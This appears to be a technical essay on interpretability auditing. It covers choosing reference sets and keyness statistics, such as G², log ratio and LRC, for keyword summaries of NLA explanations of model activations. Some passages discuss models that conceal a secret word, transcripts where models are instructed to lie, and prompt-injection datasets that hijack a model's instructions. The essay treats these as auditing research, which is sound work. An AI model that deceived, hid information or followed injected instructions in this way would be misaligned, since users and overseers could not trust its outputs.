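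The overused words recur in other comparisons. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares how people and a model continued the same kinds of text. Its English list includes "align", "crucial" and "potential", as well as words such as "revolutionize" that people rarely or never used in their continuations. According to a review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), earlier research found that neither architecture nor training data explains the overuse. The likely source is learning from human feedback, the training stage in which people's ratings of answers shape the model. Most models that write explanations have been through this stage.

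Some preferences are specific to particular models. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. They had models write the 70,680 prompts so that the wording of any one prompt would not dominate the results. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on the model's size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Openings were also repetitive. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

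Matthews and Hamilton measured the similarity of two poems by dividing the number of content words in both by the number in either. For poems of the same form and topic, the average ranged from 0.096 for the most varied model to 0.148 for the least varied, which corresponds to about 7 and 10 shared words between two poems with 40 different content words each. All the models scored above the random baselines. The models had large vocabularies but rarely used most of the words in them. The most frequent 1% of each model's vocabulary accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in a much smaller collection of published human poems.

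*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports similar overuse of particular words in fiction. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text, and "shimmered" about 2,900 times as often. The overused words were similar within a model family and differed between families. The released Gemma verbalizer is an adapted copy of Gemma-3-12B, but its stock terms are "Structured" and "Final token", so word counts from Gemma-3-12B's stories would be a poor guide to the words in the verbalizer's explanations.

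### Why ordinary English is the wrong baseline

Comparing explanations with a list of word frequencies in general English can mislead, even though such lists are free and cover most words, because they don't reflect how often the explainer normally uses each word. Suppose that "structured" occurs in 1% of ordinary passages of similar length and in 80% of the explanations of one chat. This looks like an 80-fold excess, even if the explainer uses the word just as often for other chats.

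Comparing with ordinary English can also miss words that are unusual for the explainer. Suppose "afraid" occurs in 2% of ordinary passages but in only 0.1% of the explainer's texts, because the explainer mostly writes about format and grammar. If 2% of the explanations for one conversation contain "afraid", the comparison with English shows nothing unusual. But the word is 20 times as common as in the explainer's other texts, and an auditor would want to know about it.

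The background frequency must therefore be measured by running the same explainer checkpoint, with the same settings, on other activations. Choosing those activations is a separate problem. This measurement captures the explainer's habits of phrasing, but a word may also reflect information that is present in the explainer and absent from the target model. Detecting that requires a different kind of test.

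A second explainer is a useful check, but it can't replace this measurement. If Gemma and Qwen wrote explanations the way they write poems, comparing them would show that "plea" is particular to Gemma, but "light" would appear in both and seem confirmed. NLAs are more alike than two unrelated models, because their warm starts usually come from Claude under similar prompts. If two NLAs both describe a style as "formal", they may have learned the word from the same source.

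## Building the comparison set

Which words look distinctive depends largely on the choice of activations for measuring background frequencies. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of texts, have faced a similar choice since the 1990s.

### Reference corpora in linguistics

To find the words typical of a set of texts, linguists count how often each word appears in those texts and in a second collection, the reference corpus. The keywords are the words that are unusually frequent in the texts compared with the reference corpus. The reference corpus can be general, like the 100-million-word British National Corpus, or specialized, like an author's other works.

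The size of the reference corpus seems to matter little. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd (2021), in *The Influence of the Benchmark Corpus on Keyword Analysis*, review five earlier studies. In one, Xiao and McEnery got very similar top-ten lists from reference corpora of 100 million words and one million. In another, Mike Scott, who developed the keyword program WordSmith, set out to find a bad reference corpus. He drew 22 samples of different sizes from the British National Corpus, and the keywords hardly changed. Even Shakespeare's works gave reasonable keywords for a doctor-patient conversation. Genre made more difference. When Scott compared a book profile with nine genres in turn, the agreement between keyword lists ranged from 20% to 70%.

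Pojanapunya and Watson Todd compared 400 research articles in applied linguistics with five reference corpora. Two of the resulting top-100 keyword lists shared 38.4 words on average, and only three words appeared on all five.

| Reference corpus | Some of the keywords | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Other applied linguistics articles | "chat", "anxiety", "mandarin" | Topics of particular articles |
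| Other social sciences and humanities | "lexical", "proficiency", "ESL" | The field's subject matter |
| Science and engineering articles | "they", "she", "his" | Style, especially personal pronouns |
| Academic speech | "of", "the", "by" | Written style, and education |
| British National Corpus | "students", "data", "findings" | No clear pattern |

The comparison with other applied linguistics articles was a control, because the researchers had collected both sets by the same rules. It still produced 68 keywords at a threshold that a given word should pass by chance about six times in ten billion. That calculation assumes that occurrences are independent, but an article about online chat uses "chat" over and over. Words cluster in explanations too, so someone making a keyword summary can split the reference set in half and compare the halves to see roughly how many "keywords" to expect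 when there is no real difference.

Pojanapunya and Watson Todd suggest using a general corpus to describe a type of text neutrally, or using several reference corpora side by side. They tested only one target corpus, so the pattern in the table may not hold for others. According to *Problematising characteristicness*, Scott later argued that no keyword list is definitive, partly because each depends on the reference corpus. A keyword summary should therefore name its reference set wherever it presents the words, for example "more common than in explanations of other chats".

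### Candidate reference sets for explanations

General English leaves the explainer's whole style in the results, so it is useful mainly for describing that style.

Explanations of unrelated activations by the same explainer are easy to produce and reuse. Comparing against them removes phrases the explainer uses everywhere, such as "Final token", but leaves differences due to genre, format, topic and position. The result also depends on the mix of texts in the reference set. "Structured" opened 80% of the Gemma explanations for chats and 7% of those for other texts, so a reference set with equal numbers of both has a rate of 43.5%. A typical chat will then show an excess of about 36 percentage points just because it is a chat.

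To tie a word to a property, a researcher needs activations that differ in that property and in as little else as possible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, they changed only the user's message and checked samples to make sure the task was the same. An exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just analyzed the compound in a lab. But the rewriting also removed the answer letters and made the tone conversational, so the word "exam" could appear less often in the explanations because of the format alone.

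Another option is a hard control. The same researchers included real user traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, since it can share the dark themes of safety tests. If "manipulation" is equally common in explanations of the flagged traffic and of the safety tests, the word probably reflects the theme.

Random vectors and averages of real activations may reveal a verbalizer's stock phrases, but they are doubtful sources for a background rate. A random vector has no text behind it, so any words in its explanation must come from the verbalizer. But the verbalizer learns only from real activations, and its output for a random vector may not resemble its usual writing. An average of real activations is closer to what the verbalizer learned from, though it may not match any state that the model is ever in. Averaging also shortens a vector, because differences between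 activations partly cancel. An NLA rescales every input to a fixed length, so the verbalizer receives whatever direction remains at full strength.

For claims about fine-tuning, the natural reference is the unmodified model on the same prompts. Both models read the same words, so the input text alone can't explain a difference. A researcher can explain each model's activations and compare the counts, or subtract the activations first and explain the result, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did:

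Δ<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*) = *h*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*; fine-tuned) − *h*<sub>*p*</sub>(*x*; original)

Here *x* is the prompt and *p* is the token position. Subtracting before the explainer writes anything removes what the two models share, which leaves more room in the explanation for what changed. But the explainer still adds its usual phrases, such as the genre labels that misled the judge of the financial-advice model. Explanations of differences therefore need a reference set too, such as the differences for other fine-tuned copies.

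The verbalizer was trained on the original model's activations, so it may be less reliable on a fine-tuned copy. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that it reconstructed the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies almost as well, and that reconstruction declined noticeably only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. Where reconstruction is worse, new words may come from the verbalizer's difficulty with unfamiliar input. Running it on a copy with a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning would test this.

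When a vector is a combination of others, its parts can serve as the reference. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested word analogies by adding and subtracting activations, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". An explanation of "woman" alone might mention a queen, so they also explained the third word by itself. In the analogies where the third word alone never produced the target word, the combined vector produced it in 77% to 82% of explanations.

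The last candidate is the input text. Deleting every word that occurs in it is simple but also discards real findings, such as when the model is attending to a word in the prompt. A better method is to have a language model write the same kind of explanation from the text, without the activation. If a word is equally common in both sets of explanations, the text alone was enough to produce it. A word that appears only in the explanations of activations may reflect something the model computed, or it may be one of the explainer's many false details. The model that reads the text also overuses certain words, so this works best as a second comparison.

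### Matching the settings

The two sets should come from the same explainer checkpoint, with the same prompt, temperature, length limit, token positions and number of samples per activation.

Temperature can greatly change how often rare words appear. Suppose the explainer is choosing between two words and gives the rarer one a probability of 10% at temperature 1, the setting Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. At 0.7, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues used, the probability falls to about 4%. Torrielli and colleagues always took the most likely token, so the word would never appear with their method. If a reference set is reused from another study, a word can therefore look distinctive only because the two sets were sampled at different temperatures.

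Lowering the length limit changes the mix of vocabulary in the Gemma explanations as well as the number of words, because they discuss the current token last and lose that part first. The released verbalizers for open models stop at 150 tokens, and their explanations average 130, which suggests that many end close to the limit.

A token's position in the conversation helps predict whether its explanation will concern the threat under audit. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction using only the token's place in the sequence, the length of the transcript, and the type of text the token belonged to, such as a user message or a reply. It scored between 0.65 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the target set comes from replies and the reference set from user messages, many of the keywords will reflect that difference.

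This can mislead, as it does with Liars' Bench, a collection of lying and honest transcripts. For Llama-3.3-70B, 67.5% of the explanations that the judge linked to deception came from system messages, and 85.5% came from transcripts in which the system prompt told the model to lie. If "deception" appeared in a keyword list for the lying transcripts, it would largely reflect that instruction. Torrielli and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only the final replies, where the judge found deception in 4.5% of the explanations for lies and 0.6% of the others.

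The any-of-*K* rule is fair only if the reference and target sets have the same number of samples per activation, but the reference set can cover many more activations. A small reference set makes the background rate uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used ordinary coding work, where 2 of 50 transcripts were flagged, to set an approximate noise floor of 4%, and counted 10 of 16 evaluations above 5%. With only 50 transcripts, the true floor could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so evaluations just above 5% may not exceed it.

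### When the match is too close

A reference set can resemble the target set so closely that the signal disappears. WordSmith's *thinking about keyness*, a help page for the keyword program, illustrates this with an apple. Comparing it with other apples may show that it is unusually sweet, but not that it is an apple. Comparing it with other fruit makes its round shape and thin skin stand out, while comparing it with cars and carpets shows only that it is edible.

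The Taboo organisms would lose their signal in this way. Torrielli and colleagues compared positions inside and outside the threat for their other datasets, but not for these models, because an organism conceals its word throughout the transcript. With the organism's other positions as the reference set, the secret word would be common in both sets and drop off the keyword list.

Partial overlap weakens the signal in proportion. Let *m* be the mention rate with the property, *b* the rate without it, and *c* the share of the reference set that has the property by accident. The reference set then has a mention rate of (1 − *c*)*b* + *cm*, and the measured difference is

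*m* − [(1 − *c*)*b* + *cm*] = (1 − *c*)(*m* − *b*)

If a word's rate is 20% with the property and 1% without it, a reference set in which half the samples have the property reduces the difference from 19 percentage points to 9.5.

Matching on something that the property causes can also hide the keywords that describe the property. Suppose a fine-tuned model steers every conversation toward investments. If the researcher compares its conversations only with other conversations about investments, "investment" will not stand out, even though it describes the change best. Before matching on a variable, it helps to ask whether the property could have caused it.

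### "Substring" and "phrase" in feature descriptions

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the clearest published keyword comparisons. The researchers trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, a small, older language model, varying only the random starting values. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had learned a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% had. Qwen3-32B then described the features of one autoencoder, using 15 passages per feature, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions.

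| Word | Unstable features (1,020) | Stable features (6,547) |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% ± 3.0 | 11.3% ± 0.8 |
| "starting" | 27.6% ± 2.7 | 5.2% ± 0.5 |
| "letter" | 10.8% ± 1.9 | 3.7% ± 0.5 |
| "phrase" | 4.1% ± 1.2 | 32.0% ± 1.1 |
| "expression" | 1.0% ± 0.6 | 5.8% ± 0.6 |
| "construction" | 0.8% ± 0.5 | 6.0% ± 0.6 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals in percentage points, from the standard formula 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) for a share *q* of *n* descriptions. The intervals for "substring" and "phrase" do not come close to overlapping. Descriptions of unstable features tend to be about spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while those of stable features are more often about how words work together.

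The choice of reference set was essential because "substring" is rare in ordinary English, and a comparison with general text would have made it a keyword for both groups. The same explainer described both groups under the same settings, so its tendency to use the word often can't by itself explain why one group has more than three times as many mentions.

Gerasimov and colleagues counted only descriptions that had passed a test. A model used each description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the feature, and had to be right more than 70% of the time. The test removed many bad descriptions, but it removed a larger share from the unstable group because stable features score higher. If the researchers described every feature, the test kept roughly 64% of the unstable ones and 77% of the stable ones. The researchers' percentages therefore apply only to features with fairly accurate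 descriptions.

Unstable features are also active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%. Rare features may respond to narrow spelling patterns whether or not they are stable. In another experiment, the researchers compensated for this difference in activity by removing four unstable features for every stable one, but they did not adjust the keyword counts. Comparing features that are active equally often would help. Matching on the variety of tokens that activate them would go too far, because responding to a few similar spellings is what "substring" describes.

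Another control used an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Its features were mostly unstable, yet their descriptions could still score well on the prediction test. The network's activations still depend on the input tokens, so an explainer can find real patterns in them. Anyone who claims that keywords reflect what a model has learned could use descriptions from such a network as the reference set.

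### Other languages as control words

Sometimes the comparison set can consist of other words in the same explanations. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' five transcripts with unexpected answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the comparison words were the names of the other foreign languages. Mentions of those languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not simply prone to mention foreign languages.

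This design matches the explainer, prompt, temperature and position because every count comes from the same text. But words differ in background frequency. An explainer might mention Spanish more often than Korean whatever the conversation, and "Chinese" can refer to food as well as a language. With five transcripts, a researcher can also compare a word's rate in its own transcript with its rate in the other four, which deals with both problems.

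Control words do not rule out the possibility that clues in the input prompted the mentions. The word "vodka" could lead an explainer to mention Russian but not Korean, so the mentions before that word were important. Mentions after the answer has begun are also weak evidence, because the text is in Russian by then. The published curves are averages over windows as long as 5% of the transcript. If those windows are centered, mentions will seem to begin slightly earlier than they did, so finding the exact starting point requires the unsmoothed counts.

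### A high base rate in Tensor Trust

Tensor Trust is a set of attacks that people wrote to hijack a model's instructions. Torrielli and colleagues had a judge decide whether each NLA explanation showed the model following an instruction from the input instead of its own task. The judge marked 68% of positions this way for Llama-3.3-70B and 84% to 86% for the other three models. On the other datasets, the rate never exceeded 30%.

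Most of this had nothing to do with a successful attack. The ordinary prompt in Tensor Trust tells the model to protect an access code, and explanations of a model obeying this prompt also satisfy the judge's question. Within the user's messages, the rate was 11 to 25 points lower in transcripts where the attack succeeded. A keyword summary of successful attacks alone might well list words like "instruction" and "command", and readers would probably take them for signs of the attack. To avoid this, a researcher could keep the prompt about the access code and replace the attack with a harmless message.

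The same judge gave much clearer results on OpenPromptInjection, where the attacker's instruction sits inside a user message next to ordinary data, such as a film review. The judge accepted 22% to 34% of the explanations for positions in the attacker's text and 0.4% to 1.7% of those for the rest of the message. It also accepted 28% to 47% in the system message, which states the model's real task, so including those positions in the reference set would have hidden part of the difference. Even without the system message, the comparison is between an instruction and mostly ordinary data. Showing that the explanations identify an attack, and not just an instruction, would require a reference set with legitimate instructions in the same place.

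### Which claim needs which reference set

The reference sets below all assume the same explainer and settings, except for general English and explanations written from the text alone.

| Claim | Reference set | What could still explain the word |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer favors this word | General English passages of similar length | The topics of the explained texts |
| These explanations are unusual for this explainer | A broad mix of unrelated activations | Genre, format, topic or position |
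| This chat differs from other chats | The same kinds of position in many other chats | Any difference between the chats |
| The word reflects a particular property, such as being a test | Inputs that differ only in that property | Side effects of the change to the input |
| The word belongs to one part of a text | Other positions with the same role in that text | Differences in content between the parts |
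| Fine-tuning introduced the word | The original model on the same prompts, plus a harmless fine-tuned copy | Side effects specific to that fine-tuning |
| The model learned what the word describes | The same kind of network with random weights | Differences in how well the explainer reads the two networks |
| The activation adds something to the text | Explanations written from the text alone | The explainer's inventions and the other writer's habits |
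| This word matters, and not just its category | Control words from the same category | Clues in the input and differences in background frequency |

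## Scoring how distinctive a word is

A researcher with a target set and a reference set has two counts for every word and needs a score to rank the words. Corpus linguists call this score keyness. They have proposed dozens of formulas for it, which can rank different words highest given the same counts.

### Four words to score

In an invented example, a target set holds 200 explanations (four for each of 50 activations) and a matched reference set holds 800 (four for each of 200 activations).

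| Word | Target explanations with the word | Reference explanations with the word | Mention rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "structured" | 160 | 632 | 80% and 79% |
| "book" | 44 | 168 | 22% and 21% |
| "ship" | 24 | 8 | 12% and 1% |
| "harbour" | 6 | 0 | 3% and 0% |

Let *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> be a word's counts in the target and reference sets, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> the sizes of the sets. The mention rates are then *p*<sub>1</sub> = *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> = *f*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>. Nearly all keyness scores start from a two-by-two table of these counts, which for "ship" looks like this:

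| | Target | Reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "ship" | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Does not contain "ship" | 176 | 792 | 968 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sorting by raw count puts "structured" first and "harbour" last, although "structured" is almost equally common in both sets. Sorting by the difference in mention rates is better. It puts "ship" first with 11 percentage points and "harbour" second with 3, while the other two words have 1 each. But the difference is much noisier for common words. Even if the explanations were independent, the standard error for "structured" would be about 3.2 points, so chance alone could easily rank it above "harbour".

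Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, show the effect of this noise by comparing what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they sorted words by the difference in proportions, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one. They argue that these stop words rank high because they are frequent, so the common remedy of deleting them just moves up other frequent words, such as "Senate". Deleting stop words also removes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

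Another common weighting, tf-idf, multiplies a word's relative frequency by the logarithm of 1 over the share of documents that contain it. It works for large collections but fails if the two sets are treated as two documents, because any word that occurs in both then gets a weight of ln 1 = 0. "Structured", "book" and "ship" would all score zero, and only "harbour" would score above zero.

### Chi-squared and the log-likelihood ratio

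One family of scores measures how strongly the counts contradict the assumption that a word is equally common in both sets. Under that assumption, each cell of the table has an expected count *E*, its row total times its column total divided by the grand total. The 32 mentions of "ship" should split into 6.4 and 25.6. Pearson's chi-squared adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts *O* and the expected ones:

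χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)²/*E*

This gives 62.5 for "ship", 24.1 for "harbour" and 0.1 for each of the other two. The usual way of turning χ² into a probability relies on the normal distribution, which fits poorly when the expected counts are small. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, gives the example of a word expected to occur an average of 0.1 times in a sample of 100 words. It will appear at least once in 9.5% of such samples, but the normal approximation gives a chance of 0.22%, which makes an appearance seem about 40 times less likely than it is.

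Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so this error affects most of the list. Dunning looked for associated word pairs in 31,777 words of financial text from a Swiss bank. Sorting the pairs by χ² filled the top of the ranking with pairs that occurred only once, such as "window frames" and "upholstery leathers". Of 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for the test to be valid, and all 11 contained "the".

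Dunning's alternative is the log-likelihood ratio, *G*². It compares how probable the observed counts are if each set has its own rate with how probable they are if both share one rate. For a two-by-two table, it simplifies to

*G*² = 2 Σ *O* ln(*O*/*E*)

where an empty cell contributes zero. Sorted this way, the bank's text gave pairs like "the Swiss", "previous year" and "mineral water". *G*² is always positive, so software usually adds a minus sign when the word is rarer in the target set.

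In the invented table, *G*² is 46.9 for "ship", 19.5 for "harbour" and 0.1 for the other two words. For "harbour", *G*² gives a more accurate probability than χ² does. If the word's six mentions fell at random among the 1,000 explanations, the chance that all six would land in the target set is about 6 in 100,000. *G*² implies a probability of about 1 in 100,000, and χ² implies about 1 in a million. All three probabilities are too small if explanations of the same activation share vocabulary.

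Both scores grow with the amount of data. If every count in the table were 100 times as large, *G*² would be too. "Structured" would then score 9.8, above the 6.63 that corresponds to a probability of 1%, though its mention rates would still be 80% and 79%. NLA studies have already produced millions of explanations, so a list sorted by *G*² can easily fill up with common words whose rates hardly differ.

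### Log ratio, %DIFF and the odds ratio

A second family ignores the amount of evidence and measures only how much more common the word is. The log ratio is the base-2 logarithm of *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>, so each additional point means another doubling. It is infinite for "harbour", which never occurs in the reference set. R Documentation's *keyness*, the manual page for a function that computes several of these scores, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and each total:

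log ratio = log<sub>2</sub>[(*f*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5)/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5)] − log<sub>2</sub>[(*f*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5)/(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5)]

This puts "harbour" first with 5.7, meaning it is about 52 times as common in the target set as in the reference set. "Ship" follows with 3.5, while "book" scores 0.08 and "structured" 0.02. But the score for "harbour" depends heavily on the correction. Adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 raises it to 7.9, while "ship" rises only to about 3.6. A real list would have dozens of words like "harbour", each with a handful of mentions in the target set and none in the reference set.

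%DIFF expresses the same comparison as a percentage:

%DIFF = 100 × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*p*<sub>2</sub>

"Ship" is 1,100% more common in the target set than in the reference set, "book" 4.8% and "structured" 1.3%. *Keyness* (Gabrielatos and Marchi, 2011) proposed this measure and suggested replacing a reference rate of zero with 10<sup>−19</sup>. With rates written as proportions, "harbour", which is missing from the reference set, then scores about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>%. The size of this score is arbitrary and serves only to rank such words first.

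The odds ratio compares the odds of a mention instead of the rates:

odds ratio = [*f*<sub>1</sub>/(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>)] / [*f*<sub>2</sub>/(*n*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>)]

It is 13.5 for "ship" and infinite for "harbour". According to *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023), the odds ratio, %DIFF and the log ratio sort words in the same order, and the odds ratio is very close to the ratio of rates for words that make up less than 10% of a text. Every word in ordinary text is that rare, but mention rates can be much higher. The odds ratio is 1.063 for "structured" and 1.061 for "book", which reverses the order given by the log ratio. The odds ratio and the ratio of rates differ more when the difference in mention rates is larger. A word that rises from 80% to 90% of explanations becomes only 1.125 times as common, but its odds more than double, from 4 to 9. The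 odds ratio is therefore more useful for common words.

Monroe and colleagues found the low-frequency problem in the Senate speeches. Republicans had 5.4 times the odds of using a form of "baby", which makes sense, but 7.4 times the odds of using "April". A log-odds ratio with a small constant added to each frequency put "bankruptcy" and "Chinese" among the most partisan words on abortion. "Bankruptcy" was relevant because one amendment concerned clinic protesters who might use bankruptcy to avoid fines, but few people would call it central to the debate.

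Sketch Engine, a commercial platform for corpus analysis, uses a score called SimpleMaths, which adds a constant λ to both rates before dividing them. With mention rates in percent and λ = 1, "ship" scores (12 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 6.5 and "harbour" scores (3 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 4. With λ = 0.1, "ship" scores 11 and "harbour" scores 31, so the order reverses. A larger λ moves common words up the list. R Documentation includes the measure because it is popular, but notes that it doesn't seem to have a convincing mathematical justification.

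### Significance or effect size

Most linguists sort keywords by *G*². In Sönning's review of 47 articles with keyword analyses, about 80% relied on it. Gabrielatos and Marchi argue that this contradicts the usual definition of a keyword as a word that is unusually frequent compared with some norm. By that definition, the score should measure the size of the difference in frequency, but *G*² measures how confident one can be that a difference exists.

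One study compared British broadsheet newspapers from 1993 (96 million words) and 2005 (156 million). "The" had the second-highest *G*² of all words, 32,366, although it was only 9.7% more common in one set than in the other. "Serb" and "British" had similar values of *G*², but the percentage difference in their relative frequency (%DIFF) was 1,496.5% for "Serb" and 46.6% for "British". The top 100 words by *G*² and the top 100 by %DIFF shared only three words. In a smaller comparison, between a newspaper's media section and its hard news, the two lists shared 38. Most researchers read only the top of the list, so the choice of score largely determines what they find.

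Sorting by evidence also makes sense because a keyword summary is usually meant to describe more than the sample at hand, and a ratio based on six mentions may be very different in a new sample. A list sorted by *G*² starts with the words that most clearly differ between the sets, which helps someone with a few hundred explanations who wants to know whether anything differs at all. With small sets, *G*² is also unlikely to rank a word highly for a trivial difference, because there is too little data to detect one.

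The two sides partly agree, because Gabrielatos and Marchi also want to exclude differences that are not statistically significant. Many researchers do the same, using *G*² as a filter and sorting the remaining words by log ratio. But the filter hardly reduces the log ratio's preference for rare words. "Harbour" passes easily with a *G*² of 19.5 and still ranks above "ship". Evert found the same in *Measuring Keyness* after plotting the scores for all combinations of target and reference counts.

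### A cautious estimate of the ratio

Evert's own proposal, called LRC, sorts words by the smallest ratio that is still reasonably compatible with the counts. Start with all the mentions of a word in both sets and ask what share of them fell in the target set. For "ship", it was 24 of 32, or 75%. If the word were equally common in both sets, the share would be about 20%, because the target set holds 20% of the explanations. A standard exact method (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives a confidence interval for this share. If *L* is its lower limit, the cautious log ratio is

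LRC = log<sub>2</sub>[*n*<sub>2</sub>*L* / (*n*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *L*))]

If the interval includes the share expected by chance, the score is 0. For words rarer in the target set, the formula uses the upper limit instead, which again moves the estimate toward no difference.

Evert widens the interval according to the number of words tested. With four words, *L* is 51.8% for "ship", so the word is at least 4.3 times as common in the target set, and its LRC is 2.1. All six mentions of "harbour" fell in the target set, but six mentions are compatible with a share as low as 42.9%, which gives a ratio of 3.0 and an LRC of 1.6. "Ship" therefore ranks first, and "structured" and "book" score 0. With a more realistic 1,000 candidate words, the LRC falls to 1.3 for "ship" and 0 for "harbour".

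LRC needs no added constant or minimum frequency, and its value is easy to explain, since a score of 2 means "at least four times as common". But it treats mentions as rare events, like counts of a word in a long text, which makes it too cautious for words that appear in most explanations. Suppose a word appears in 180 of the 200 target explanations (90%) and 640 of the 800 reference explanations (80%). *G*² is 12.1, which is strong evidence of a difference if the explanations are independent. But LRC is 0, because the target set contains 22% of the word's mentions, too close to the expected 20% for this method to detect a difference.

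### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues combine size and certainty by adding imaginary data to both sets. The imaginary data contain each word at its usual rate, so they pull every comparison toward no difference, an effect called shrinkage. They represent a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution that describes the word frequencies expected before seeing the counts. The prior is called informative because it reflects real differences in frequency, such as "the" being far more common than "nuclear".

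The original method counts occurrences of words. When counting explanations, each word has just two possible outcomes, present or absent, and the same formulas apply. Let α<sub>0</sub> be the number of imaginary explanations added to each set and α<sub>*w*</sub> the number of them that contain word *w*. If the usual rate comes from both sets combined, then

α<sub>*w*</sub> = α<sub>0</sub> × (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>)/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>)

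The difference in log-odds is

δ = ln[(*f*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>*w*</sub>)/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>0</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>*w*</sub>)] − ln[(*f*<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>*w*</sub>)/(*n*<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>0</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> − α<sub>*w*</sub>)]

and its approximate variance is

σ² = 1/(*f*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>*w*</sub>) + 1/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>0</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>*w*</sub>) + 1/(*f*<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>*w*</sub>) + 1/(*n*<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>0</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> − α<sub>*w*</sub>)

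The score is the z-score δ/σ, the difference divided by its standard error. Monroe and colleagues also give a shorter variance formula, with only the first and third terms, which works when a word makes up a tiny share of the text but not when it appears in 80% of explanations.

With α<sub>0</sub> = 100, each set gains 100 imaginary explanations. "Ship" occurs in 3.2% of all 1,000 explanations, so 3.2 of the imaginary ones in each set contain it. Its estimated rate in the target set falls from 12% to 9.1% (27.2/300), and δ falls from 2.60 to 2.07. The standard error is 0.36, which gives a z-score of 5.7. "Structured" and "book" both score 0.3.

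For "harbour", α<sub>*w*</sub> is 0.6 and δ is 3.52, which is larger than for "ship". But the third term of the variance is 1/(0 + 0.6), or about 1.7, because there is almost no information about how rare the word is in the reference set. The z-score is therefore only 2.6. A word with a single mention in the target set and none in the reference set would have almost the same δ, 3.50, but a z-score of 1.1. Rare words therefore move down the list mainly because δ is divided by its standard error. The variance formula assumes that the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones, and a count of zero is not, so the z-score for a word like "harbour" is suitable for sorting but not for calculating an exact probability.

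A larger α<sub>0</sub> means more shrinkage. With α<sub>0</sub> = 1,000, the z-score falls to 3.6 for "ship" and 2.2 for "harbour". Monroe and colleagues set α<sub>0</sub> to 500 words per party per day, roughly what each party usually said about a topic. They estimated each word's usual rate from speeches on all topics. Someone working with explanations could likewise use a broad collection by the same explainer, which would give better estimates for words that are rare in the two sets.

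In the Senate data, z-scores without this prior already showed the main difference between the parties. Republicans spoke about babies and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose. But some function words remained on the lists. Adding the prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top 20, and words including "alive", "infant" and "brutal" took their place.

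The z-score still grows with the size of the sets, as *G*² does, and the imaginary data have less effect as the real data accumulate. With enough explanations, a difference of one percentage point will score highly unless α<sub>0</sub> grows too.

| Score | "structured" | "book" | "ship" | "harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count in the target set | 160 | 44 | 24 | 6 |
| Difference in mention rate, in points | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
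| χ² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62.5 | 24.1 |
| *G*² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 46.9 | 19.5 |
| Log ratio with 0.5 added | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| %DIFF | 1.3% | 4.8% | 1,100% | undefined |
| Odds ratio | 1.063 | 1.061 | 13.5 | infinite |
| LRC for four words | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Log-odds z-score with α<sub>0</sub> = 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

### Dispersion

None of these scores depends on how the 24 mentions of "ship" are spread across activations. The mentions could come from six activations whose explanations all contain the word, or from 24 activations with one mention each. The second pattern is better evidence that the word describes the set as a whole.

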